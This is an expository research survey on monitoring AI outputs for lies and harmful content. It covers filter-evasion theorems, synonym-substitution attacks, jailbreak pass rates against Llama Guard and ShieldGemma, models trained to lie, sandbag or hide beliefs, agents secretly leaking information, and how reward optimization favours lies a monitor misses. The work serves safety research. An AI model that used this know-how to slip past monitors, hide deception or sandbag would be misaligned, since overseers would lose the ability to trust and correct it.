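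Falsehoods about private facts are the clearest case. "I inspected the bridge on Tuesday" may be true when one engineer writes it and false when another does. If honest and dishonest engineers write identical reports, the total variation distance (TV) between their reports is 0, and no detector that sees only the reports can beat guessing. A larger observer wouldn't help, but an entry log could expose the dishonest engineer. The two models that deny having a hidden goal in the same words are another example.

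Predictions have a similar problem. Nobody can be certain in January whether the bridge will reopen in March, and an honest forecast may turn out wrong. The monitor can still check whether the article supports the forecast.

Vague claims are hard to label consistently. One annotator may accept "the repairs will be costly" while another marks it as unsupported. If the same text can get either label, even a perfect reader will disagree with some of the labels. A generator that has learned to avoid precise figures might write many such sentences. That would be an improvement if the old figures were invented, but the vague sentences could still mislead readers.

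A summary can also mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose the article reports that the bridge has closed and that a temporary one has opened beside it. The summary mentions only the closure, so readers assume that the town is cut off. A probe for unsupported claims should give this summary a low score, because the article supports its claim. A probe trained on misleading omissions might catch it, because the observer has the article. If the article didn't mention the temporary bridge either, the observer would need another source.

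Some of these cases become easier with more text from the same source. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that even a small total variation distance between two sources grows toward 1 as independent samples accumulate. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of dishonest engineers' reports and 40% of honest engineers' reports. One report is weak evidence, but with 100 independent reports from each engineer, a cutoff of 50 reports containing the phrase would misclassify only about 2% of the engineers.

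Sadasivan and colleagues object that samples are often correlated and may be few. Another problem for a monitor is that this method identifies dishonest engineers but not which of their reports are false. It also fails completely if TV is exactly 0.

### Harmful content must be usable

A false claim succeeds if the reader believes it, and it may work best when nobody can check it. Harmful instructions, however, have to give the recipient a new ability, so a generator that evades the monitor by making cyberattack instructions too vague to follow also removes the harm.

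At least one reader, the recipient, must be able to get the harmful content out of the text. An observer that fails to recognize instructions inside a story probably has a fixable weakness, because the content is still there in plain language. Concealment is more serious if the recipient has something the observer lacks, such as a secret shared with the generator, earlier messages that give the text its meaning, specialist knowledge, or more time. An observer typically has a fraction of a second for each text, while a determined recipient could spend weeks on it.

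Whether a text is harmful can also depend on who receives it. The same explanation of a software flaw helps an administrator fix the flaw and an attacker exploit it. If the label depends on the reader's intentions, harmful and harmless texts overlap and TV falls below 1. Developers can avoid the overlap by deciding which information to block regardless of who asks, but then some administrators won't get the explanation they need.

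Some harmful text works even if the recipient doesn't understand what is wrong with it. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. A manager might follow the plan without noticing the exclusion. For a monitor, such a plan is closer to a misleading summary than to instructions for an attack.

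### The limit on outside filters

Ball and colleagues also prove that no efficient outside filter can catch harmful output from every possible model. For any model and any prompt, there is a measure of harm and a second model, about as fast as the first, whose responses to harmful requests are harmful by that measure. No efficient filter can tell these responses from the first model's response to the original prompt, even if the filter runs for longer than the second model. A probe on an observer is an efficient filter, so the theorem applies to it.

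The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning problems that are quick to create but take a long, fixed number of steps to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have several candidates, though their security rests on unproven assumptions. The harmful content is locked behind such a puzzle inside text that otherwise seems ordinary. A recipient who spends enough time can unlock it, but the filter can't. In terms of the bound, TV is close to 1, while the gap any efficient detector can achieve is close to 0.

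A companion theorem applies only to prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Such filters are common because companies don't want to pay for a second large model to check every request.

The paper's theorems are narrower than the title of its 2025 version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, suggests. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out that the prompt theorem constructs a new, malicious model. It doesn't show that an ordinary deployed model can already get harmful requests past a filter. The output theorem has the same structure and also constructs the measure of harm.

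Ball and colleagues respond that an outside filter has to work whatever is inside the model, so one counterexample is enough. Such a counterexample is a good reason not to promise regulators a filter that works on every model, but it is much weaker evidence about what a particular generator will do. Ball and colleagues also accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. Plain instructions for an attack are usually closer to that case than to a locked puzzle.

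Their experiments don't settle the matter either. They tested two small filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety measures. Llama Guard let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%, and simple encryption raised these figures to as much as 88% and 92%. Between 59% and 90% of the resulting responses then passed the output filter, though this count includes any harmless ones. The results are good evidence that those filters were weak, but a stronger filter might have done much better.

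Ordinary training against a monitor seems unlikely to produce anything like the model in the proof. The generator would have to learn to construct the puzzles, and the recipient would have to know there was something to solve. A partly working puzzle earns no reward, while a small change of wording may lower the monitor's score immediately. A capable generator that set out to hide harmful content would be a more serious concern. Hiding a falsehood this way wouldn't deceive readers, because they would never see the claim.

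## Rewording, prompted lies and models taught to lie

Replacing a few words with synonyms is often enough to get text past a filter, without anything as elaborate as a time-lock puzzle. Researchers have tested ordinary text classifiers against such changes for years. More recent experiments test detectors on language models told or trained to lie. Neither group of experiments involved training a generator on the detector's score, so the detectors faced weaker pressure than a generator optimized against a monitor would apply.

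### Changing the words but not the meaning

Work on such attacks began with image classifiers, which can give a different answer after pixel changes that nobody would notice. In text, replacing a word is always a visible change, so attacks have mostly tried to preserve the meaning, as *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) explains. For example, a program can translate a sentence into another language and back, which usually gives the same statement in different words.

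Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, write the requirement as

G(x, x̃) ≤ ε

Here x is the original text, x̃ is the altered text, G is an estimate of how much they differ, and ε is the largest difference that would escape notice. An attack succeeds if G is at most ε and the classifier gets the altered text wrong. Since G is only an estimate, some successful attacks may still change the meaning.

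Wang and Lin tested classifiers with two older attack programs, TextFooler and TextBugger. One classifier, built on a model called BGE-M3, could tell whether a movie review was positive or negative 93.4% of the time. After TextFooler had changed the reviews, its accuracy was 6.6%. The attack success rate counts only reviews that the classifier had got right to begin with:

(93.36 − 6.59) / 93.36 ≈ 93%

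TextFooler needed an average of about 91 queries to the classifier for each successful attack. A generator that tries one wording after another until a monitor stops flagging it would be doing much the same thing.

The table gives the accuracy of another classifier, BERT, before and after TextFooler's changes. The second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, is closer to checking a summary against an article.

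| Defence | Reviews, before | Reviews, after | Inference, before | Inference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 6.6% | 92.8% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 92.6% | 8.7% | 93.1% | 50.2% |
| Adversarial training (FreeLB) | 92.0% | 8.6% | 93.6% | 47.0% |
| Adversarial training (TAVAT) | 92.6% | 10.7% | 92.3% | 52.2% |
| Temperature scaling (TTSO++) | 91.8% | 43.3% | 93.7% | 54.5% |

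Adversarial training, which *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a standard approach, means training the classifier on altered examples that raise its error. Trying out every replacement word would take too long, so the three methods in the table shift the vectors that stand for the words instead. A shifted vector may not correspond to any real word, which probably explains why the gains are so small. These methods also made training another classifier, RoBERTa, between 2.2 and 10.2 times as slow. (Adversarial training may work better for observers, which a later section discusses.)

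Temperature scaling did much better on the reviews. During training it divides the classifier's raw scores by a large number before turning them into probabilities, which keeps the classifier from becoming overconfident. The classifier still lost more than half its accuracy under attack, and the real loss may be greater because Wang and Lin's attack programs date from before 2021, ran with default settings and were not adapted to this defence. Wang and Lin also warn that some classifiers only look robust because their probabilities barely move when a word changes, so the attack program can't detect which changes help.

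Certified defences guarantee that no attack within stated limits can change the classifier's answer. One is random masking, which *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) cites among other methods. Suppose a review has 20 words. The classifier labels many copies, each with 4 random words visible and the rest hidden, and the majority label becomes the answer. If an attacker replaces one word, only 20% of the copies show the new word. The rest are unchanged, so the vote can shift by at most 20 points. If 75% of the copies were labelled "negative" before the attack, at least 55% still will be.

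For d replaced words, the largest possible shift is

1 − C(20 − d, 4) / C(20, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. That is 37 points for two words and 51 for three, at which point even a unanimous vote isn't safe. According to *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, most such methods are for conventional models such as sentence classifiers, and certified robustness is comparatively unexplored for large generative models. A generator also writes its text from scratch, so nothing limits it to two changed words.

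An attack developed on one classifier may also work on another. Two classifiers trained on the same reviews are likely to learn the same shortcuts, such as treating the word "dull" as near-proof of a bad review. Replacing it with "unhurried" could then fool both. Wang and Lin attacked each classifier directly, so their results don't measure how often this happens. Similarly, if two observers fit their probes on the same labeled summaries, the second might miss many of the falsehoods that the first misses.

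### When one word changes the truth

When an attack rewords a movie review to fool a classifier, the right answer is supposed to stay the same. A review that calls the plot "tedious" instead of "dull" is still negative, so a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake.

Factual claims need more care. Suppose an article puts the cost of bridge repairs at $2 million and the summary says $4 million. If the generator rewords the summary as "the bill will come to four million dollars", the summary is still wrong and a good monitor should still flag it. If the generator only changes the 4 to a 2, the summary becomes correct and the monitor should not flag it.

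A truth monitor can therefore fail by reacting to a harmless rewording or by missing a one-word change that makes a claim false. Protecting against the first failure can make the second more likely. The masking defence guarantees the same answer after any one-word replacement, including replacing 4 with 2. If the guarantee covers both versions of the summary, the monitor must be wrong about one of them. A defence that covers only true synonyms avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide which words count as synonyms.

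This also affects how to count evasions. A test on movie reviews can reuse the original label after each change, but a rewritten claim needs a new fact check.

### Instructed and trained liars

Rewording experiments start from an existing text, while research on lie detection starts from a model that produces a statement it believes to be false. The model can word that statement in any way, but usually nobody has asked it to avoid a particular detector.

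*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute in June, compared lies that models were told to tell with lies they were trained to tell. To test instructed lies, the researchers took trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and asked them again under one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged. The test covered 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

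Trained lies are harder to study because training can change what a model believes. A model that has learned to call the sky green might now believe it, or might say it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing trained liars and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs their lies were supposed to contradict.

They therefore trained 13 lying models of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. The models were trained to hide seven behaviors, including inventing academic citations and doing badly at math on purpose. For each behavior, they wrote a prompt describing it, collected the model's answers, had another model edit them slightly and trained the original model on the edited answers without the prompt. The resulting models describe the behavior in their private reasoning but deny it in their answers.

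One of these models believes that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form *allée* when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender when asked directly. On new indirect questions like the translation request, models built on the older base model acted on their belief about gender 60% of the time, and those built on the newer one did so 78% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of a real belief, since many of the questions could be answered without using it.

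Three of the four detectors use the liar's own internals, like the self-probes described earlier. The Apollo probe averages its score over the tokens of the answer. The Did-You-Lie probe uses the activations at the model's yes or no when it is asked whether it lied. The Unrelated Questions detector uses no activations, and instead compares the probabilities of yes and no on 50 questions about other things. The fourth detector is an outside judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which gets only text, including the liar's private reasoning.

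Balanced accuracy, the main measure in the study, is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5. The table gives medians for the three detectors that use the liar's internals:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
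| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's scores on trained liars are still somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.75, well above chance. But its threshold came from a different kind of text, where it flagged 1% of ordinary answers. A detector that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of (0.05 + 0.99)/2 = 0.52.

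Training is not the only reason for the drops. When Cooney and colleagues instructed ordinary models to keep the user's gender secret, without training them to do so, the Apollo and Unrelated Questions detectors were already near chance. They apparently can't detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed models, so training probably caused its drop.

The outside judge did best on models trained to lie, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This isn't strong evidence that outside observers can detect such lies, because the researchers kept only lies where the private reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and the judge could read that reasoning. An observer that checks finished text would see only the denial, unless the developer also gave it the reasoning.

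All four detectors detected instructed lies better in more capable models. The rank correlation between detection and capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody knows yet whether trained lies follow the same trend. Even on instructed lies, the best probe on GLM 5.1, one of the stronger models, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other evidence.

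Earlier results had looked better. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Apollo probe, reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also said that the test was fairly easy, because most of the deception was obvious from the full transcript.

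None of these lying models was trained using a detector's score, so the sharp drops in detector performance on models taught to lie occurred without that pressure. Cooney and colleagues consider training such models directly against detectors an important next step. Cundy and Gleave had already included a lie detector in training, and a later section covers their results.

### A weaker judge that sees only the text

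Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest held that July, tested something closer to an outside observer. It invited teams to build lie detectors for a range of models that would lie in different ways. In the black-box track, a detector could use the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a separate judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. The judge was much weaker than the suspects, which had between 27 and 120 billion parameters. In the white-box track, detectors could also use the suspect's activations and output probabilities.

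EleutherAI, a research organization that led both tracks for most of the month, has published its methods. Its text-only detector works in two phases. The judge first answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then rewrites the reply as a numbered list of plain claims. After that, it decides twice whether the reply is honest or deceptive, with the two options in reverse order the second time to cancel out any preference for one position.

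The contest had two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The table shows AUROCs on them, with ranges over the three families of suspect models:

| Detector | Uses | Iris | Notus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompted judge | Text | 0.95–0.97 | 0.53–0.61 | 0.758 |
| EleutherAI's judge | Text | 0.96–0.98 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.926 |
| Best of the organizers' probes | Suspect's activations | 0.48–0.95 | 0.46–0.62 | 0.644 |
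| EleutherAI's combined detector | Text and suspect's internals | 0.98–0.99 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.945 |

Access to the suspect model's internals raised EleutherAI's average by only about 0.02. Most of that gain came from showing the suspect its own conversation as if another model had written it and asking whether the reply was honest, which doesn't require activations. EleutherAI used a probe only when the transcript contained tool use and the judge found no claims it could check.

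These scores are probably a little too high, because the teams could submit a new version every half hour and see its score on the same data. A rival team, SAIN, overtook EleutherAI in both tracks on the last day, scoring about 0.95 and 0.97. Iris was also too easy, since the simplest judge nearly solved it.

The text alone revealed so much partly because many of the lies were claims such as "Fiji is not a country", which a judge can check against its own knowledge. But EleutherAI found that a judge could detect some lies even when every reply was identical. The team picked 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five, and 60 that it had got wrong every time. They then paired every question with the same reply, a polite statement that the model didn't know the answer. The reply was false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest.

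Three judges from different model families had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76 on these conversations. They seem to have relied on their own knowledge: if the judge knew the answer, the suspect probably did too. Knowing whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer a question correctly was enough to predict the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. Once EleutherAI accounted for this, the judges' verdicts did not detectably improve the prediction.

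Having similar knowledge to the generator helps an outside observer here, but it makes mistakes harder to catch. If a generator makes something up because it lacks a fact, an observer with similar training will often lack it too. When one of the two models didn't know an answer, the other didn't know it either about 96% of the time, compared with an overall rate of roughly 23%. The method also fails on secrets. The judges were at chance when the denials were about the suspect itself and couldn't be checked against outside knowledge.

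Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, ran a similar comparison with the liar's own activations. In one dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question that they can answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of this kind, so a rule that flags every "I don't know" gets an AUROC of 0.916 without detecting lies. To remove this shortcut, they compared only replies with identical wording. A direction built from questions that the model could or couldn't answer separated lies from honest denials clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

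Probes on the liar's activations were also unreliable across different kinds of lies. After the contest, EleutherAI ran five linear probes on 28 datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but scored lies significantly lower than honest answers on at least one.

### Does more varied training data help?

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that earlier linear lie probes differ mainly in their training data, so an obvious remedy for the reversals is to train on many kinds of lies at once. Two teams tried this in 2026 and got quite different results.

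For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labeled examples in 12 settings, such as roleplay, flattery and pretending to be bad at chess. They trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. These detectors work from the transcript, but each started from the same weights as the model that lied. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training. On other kinds it was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than a plain prompt, and combining more datasets didn't help.

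The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looks like. Training on examples of a model denying that it can draw with text characters helped them detect deliberately bad chess, where the model also pretends to be unable to do something, but training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay.

The same study also found that, without any extra training, models were better at judging a transcript when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. Larger models were generally better at this, and Qwen3-235B reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. This result is more encouraging for outside observers because judging a transcript in the third person requires only the text, so another model could do it.

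Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organization FAR.AI, had more success with training data. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In half of them, the model's last reply contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, and in the other half it is honest. The probes read the tested model's activations at six layers.

In one test, agents worked on an assigned task while some secretly pursued another, such as leaking information. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that saw only the text of the agent's actions. On a second benchmark, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The gap was wider at strict thresholds. With the largest Qwen agent and a false positive rate of 1%, the share of steps flagged after the secret task had begun was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for the best probe than for Kimi K3,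 an outside monitor.

FAR.AI also tested its probes on the newer half of Cooney and colleagues' trained liars, where their median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The training data are the most likely reason for at least part of the improvement. The Did-You-Lie probe was trained only on questions about which country a city is in, while FAR.AI's probes kept improving on the agent tests as their training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 examples. Making the probe more complex matters less. In a closely related test on eight liars, the median AUROC was 0.90 for a simple linear probe and 0.91 for the most complex one.

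The test may also have been easier. FAR.AI used only liars built on the newer Qwen model, and it wrote and screened many of its own questions. In the related test, the researchers also asked each liar whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of its two possible replies. This method had a median AUROC of 0.91, as good as the best probe. A probe's high score is less impressive if asking the liars directly works just as well.

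The difference between the two studies also shrinks when the false positive rate has to be low. At a 2% false positive rate, FAR.AI's most elaborate probe caught a median of 40% of the lies in the related test, which is too few for a reliable monitor even if its AUROC is above 0.9. Its balanced accuracy was about (0.40 + 0.98)/2 = 0.69, not far above the 0.65 of the Did-You-Lie probe. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different questions and set their thresholds differently.

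The weakest result was an AUROC of 0.63, for the model that does badly at math on purpose. When the conversation contained an earlier example of the model doing this, the AUROC rose to 0.93. It rose less for the other models taught to lie, but the pattern was the same, so a hidden belief seems to be easier to detect when the conversation has brought it up.

Hopkins and colleagues' disappointing result and FAR.AI's better one might both be right. FAR.AI used far more examples, more varied sources and larger models, and it did not change the models' weights. Its labels were also more reliable. A check by another model suggested that about 0.7% of them were wrong. Hopkins and colleagues changed roughly a quarter of their original labels after rechecking them, and still found the new ones hard to trust.

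An outside observer could also learn from FIBS. The dataset's labels depend on the transcript and general knowledge, not on which model wrote the text, and for most of the models FAR.AI probed, all the training transcripts came from other models. But in the tests, each probe used the activations of the model whose behavior it was judging. When a secret task shows in the agent's actions, a separate observer might do about as well as these probes, since the text monitors came close. It still couldn't tell identically worded denials of a hidden goal apart.

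## Why optimization finds the errors of a fixed score

Nobody rewarded the lying models in those tests for getting past a detector. If a developer adds such a reward, the generator can end up telling mostly lies that the monitor misses, even if the monitor is fairly accurate. A short formula shows when this happens.

### The objective and its optimum

Training with a KL penalty looks for the generator π that maximizes

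J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The sum is the average reward r(y) over the texts y that the generator writes. As before, β sets the strength of the KL penalty and π₀ is the reference model, usually the generator as it was before this training. The best possible generator under this objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

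At the optimum, moving a little probability from one text to another cannot improve the objective, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every text. Solving for π(y) gives the formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a similar short proof and describes the result as the original model "exponentially" tilted by the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats π₀ as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

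Rewards enter the formula only through r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β from one experiment therefore means little in another unless the rewards are on the same scale.

### A worked example

Suppose 70% of a generator's answers are truthful at the start, 25% are lies that the monitor detects, and 5% are lies that it misses. A truthful answer earns a reward of 1, a detected lie earns −1, and an undetected lie earns 2. The undetected lie might earn more than a truthful answer because another part of the reward favors exact figures and the generator has made one up.

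At β = 1, the undetected lies get a weight of 0.05 × e² ≈ 0.37. The truthful answers get 0.70 × e ≈ 1.90, and the detected lies 0.25 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.09. Dividing each by the total gives the new shares:

| Answers | Reward | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1 | 70% | 80% | 20% |
| Detected lies | −1 | 25% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| Undetected lies | 2 | 5% | 16% | 80% |

At β = 1 the training does some good, reducing lies of both kinds from 30% to about 20% of answers. At β = 0.25 it does serious harm, but would look like a complete success on the monitor, whose flags fall from 25% of answers to almost none.

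Now suppose that a better monitor is used, so that at the start undetected lies make up only 0.5% of answers and detected lies make up 29.5%. At β = 0.25, the share of undetected lies after training is about 28% instead of 80%, which is still 56 times the starting share.

The ratio of undetected lies to truthful answers shows what a developer can change:

undetected / truthful = (starting ratio) × exp(bonus/β)

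The bonus is the extra reward for an undetected lie over a truthful answer, here 2 − 1 = 1. Cutting the miss rate tenfold cuts the ratio tenfold. The bonus and the KL penalty act through the exponential, so moderate changes in them can matter as much. With the original monitor, halving the bonus at β = 0.25 reduces the share of undetected lies from 80% to 35%, and doubling β instead has nearly the same effect. In the other direction, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.16 cancels the whole benefit of the better monitor. (Cundy and Gleave measured the effects of both the detection rate and the KL penalty, with results that the next section describes.)

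However, a stronger KL penalty keeps the generator near its starting point in every respect, so detected lies still make up 4% of answers at β = 1.

### Rare errors

The example gives all undetected lies the same reward, but some will get better scores from the monitor than others. Suppose that one answer in a million contains an odd phrase that earns a reward of 5. At β = 0.25, these answers have a total weight of 0.000001 × e²⁰ ≈ 485, while all the other answers together have a weight of about 187. At the optimum, the odd phrase would appear in 72% of answers.

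Such an error would barely change the monitor's AUROC, which averages over ordinary text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, makes the same point about learned rewards, which can be accurate on average while optimization concentrates on the regions where their errors are large and systematic.

The formula describes where training would end if it succeeded completely, but actual training may never find the phrase. Reinforcement learning can only reward texts that the generator writes, and a run that samples 100,000 answers would probably miss a one-in-a-million phrase. Common errors are therefore a more immediate danger than very rare ones.

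### When undetected lies earn nothing extra

If an undetected lie receives the same reward as a truthful answer, the bonus is zero and the exponential equals 1. Training then removes the detected lies and leaves the other two groups in their original proportion of 5 to 70. Undetected lies end up as 6.7% of answers, however small β is, or 0.7% with the better monitor. Undetected lies also decline if they receive less reward than the truth, for example because the generator has to do extra work to keep its story consistent.

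So a monitor's misses do little harm unless something rewards the generator for them. A pass-or-fail monitor doesn't do this by itself, because a missed lie and a truthful answer get the same reward. The incentive usually has to come from another part of the reward, such as users' preference for confident answers. A graded score can also create it, if some false texts score better than typical true ones.

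Real training may not preserve the proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a generator can't represent the exact optimum, a small β pushes it toward a few outputs that reliably earn the reward. Under a pass-or-fail monitor, those outputs could be false ones that pass.

### How reward models fail under pressure

The best measurements of this kind of failure come from reward models, which learn to predict which of two responses a person will prefer. A standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a score R and sets

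P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

Developers fit a score to a large set of human comparisons and then train a generator to raise that score. The generator has over-optimized when the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this develops. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, 90,000 of which were used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized against a proxy and scored the result with the gold model.

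One method was best-of-n sampling, in which the generator writes n responses and the proxy picks its favorite. The researchers computed how far this moves the output from the original generator with

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 3.6 for 100 responses and 10.0 for 60,000. Later work, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reviews, treats the formula as an upper bound. Best-of-n sampling can apply nearly as much pressure per unit of KL as the ideal optimum. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), a variant that draws a random number of responses comes within 0.007 of the optimum's KL.

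With d for the square root of the KL, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d (a − c·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − c·log d)

The constants a and c depend on the method and the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. For best-of-n the peak is at d = a/(2c). If a = 1 and c = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL of 6.25 and about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it still fit at 60,000, which is decent evidence that the curve describes more than the data it was chosen to fit.

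Larger proxies had smaller values of c, so the gold score fell less under optimization. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A generator with 6 billion parameters didn't exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion.

The KL penalty let the proxy score climb higher for a given KL but didn't improve the gold score at that KL. It therefore worked much like stopping the training early, and was less useful than the worked example might suggest. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, so a KL that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

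### Noise and unfamiliar text

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from simple noise. If the proxy score equals the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both average zero, the expected quality of a response with proxy score s is

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and noise have equal variance, any gain in the proxy score raises expected quality by half as much. Noise of this kind wastes effort, but expected quality still rises whenever the proxy score does.

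Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better within the training data, and a proxy that learns this will keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping. A probe could fail in the same way if copied wording usually accompanies faithful summaries in its training data.

In these experiments, Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 series, which they didn't think could deliberately manipulate a proxy. They advise caution in extrapolating the curves to models that can.

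### Whether the curves still hold

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve for reinforcement learning to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The curve fit well, but a simple quadratic in d fit about equally well, so the exact formula may not matter much.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they proved that the true gain grows at most in proportion to

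√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons. Once K passes roughly log M, extra optimization can't produce further true gains, and it may do damage. Ten times as many comparisons raise log M by only 2.3.

The experiments tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the peak gold score over values of n up to 8,192. With noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fit almost equally well (0.990 against 0.992), so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence that returns diminish steeply. The experiments reweighted or selected responses from a fixed model and didn't train a generator.

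Developers can also retrain the proxy as the generator changes. Gao and colleagues predicted from their curve that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add c·d·log k to the final gold score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tried four rounds with a small generator of 410 million parameters in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

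Keeping the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting each round from the original generator was also safer, because a generator carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimization. This suggests that retraining a monitor's probe may not be enough if the generator keeps the behavior it learned against the old probe.

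### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging several of them should leave less to exploit. How much less depends on ρ, the average correlation between their errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from the standard formula for the variance of the average error of J judges:

v = σ² (1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J)

Here σ² is the variance of one judge's error. If ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 60% of σ², and no number of judges can reduce it below 50%.

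They then prove that, if very large errors are rare, picking the best of K responses overstates quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from a constant offset. With σ = 1, this limit is 2.6 for one judge and 32 responses, and 2.9 for five judges and 1,000 responses, so sampling more responses can cancel the benefit of the extra judges.

In a test on grade-school math problems, a small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and one was chosen by the average score of five judges. This method chose a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, roughly 3 percentage points more than single judges did on average, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Averaging reduced score inflation more clearly than it improved the choices, and none of the other ways of combining the judges reliably chose better answers.

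Some methods also subtract a penalty when the judges disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several of these rules are versions of one pessimistic reward:

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the ensemble. When β is very large, this is the plain average, and when β is close to zero it is the lowest score that any member gives. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², it is exactly μ − σ²/(2β).

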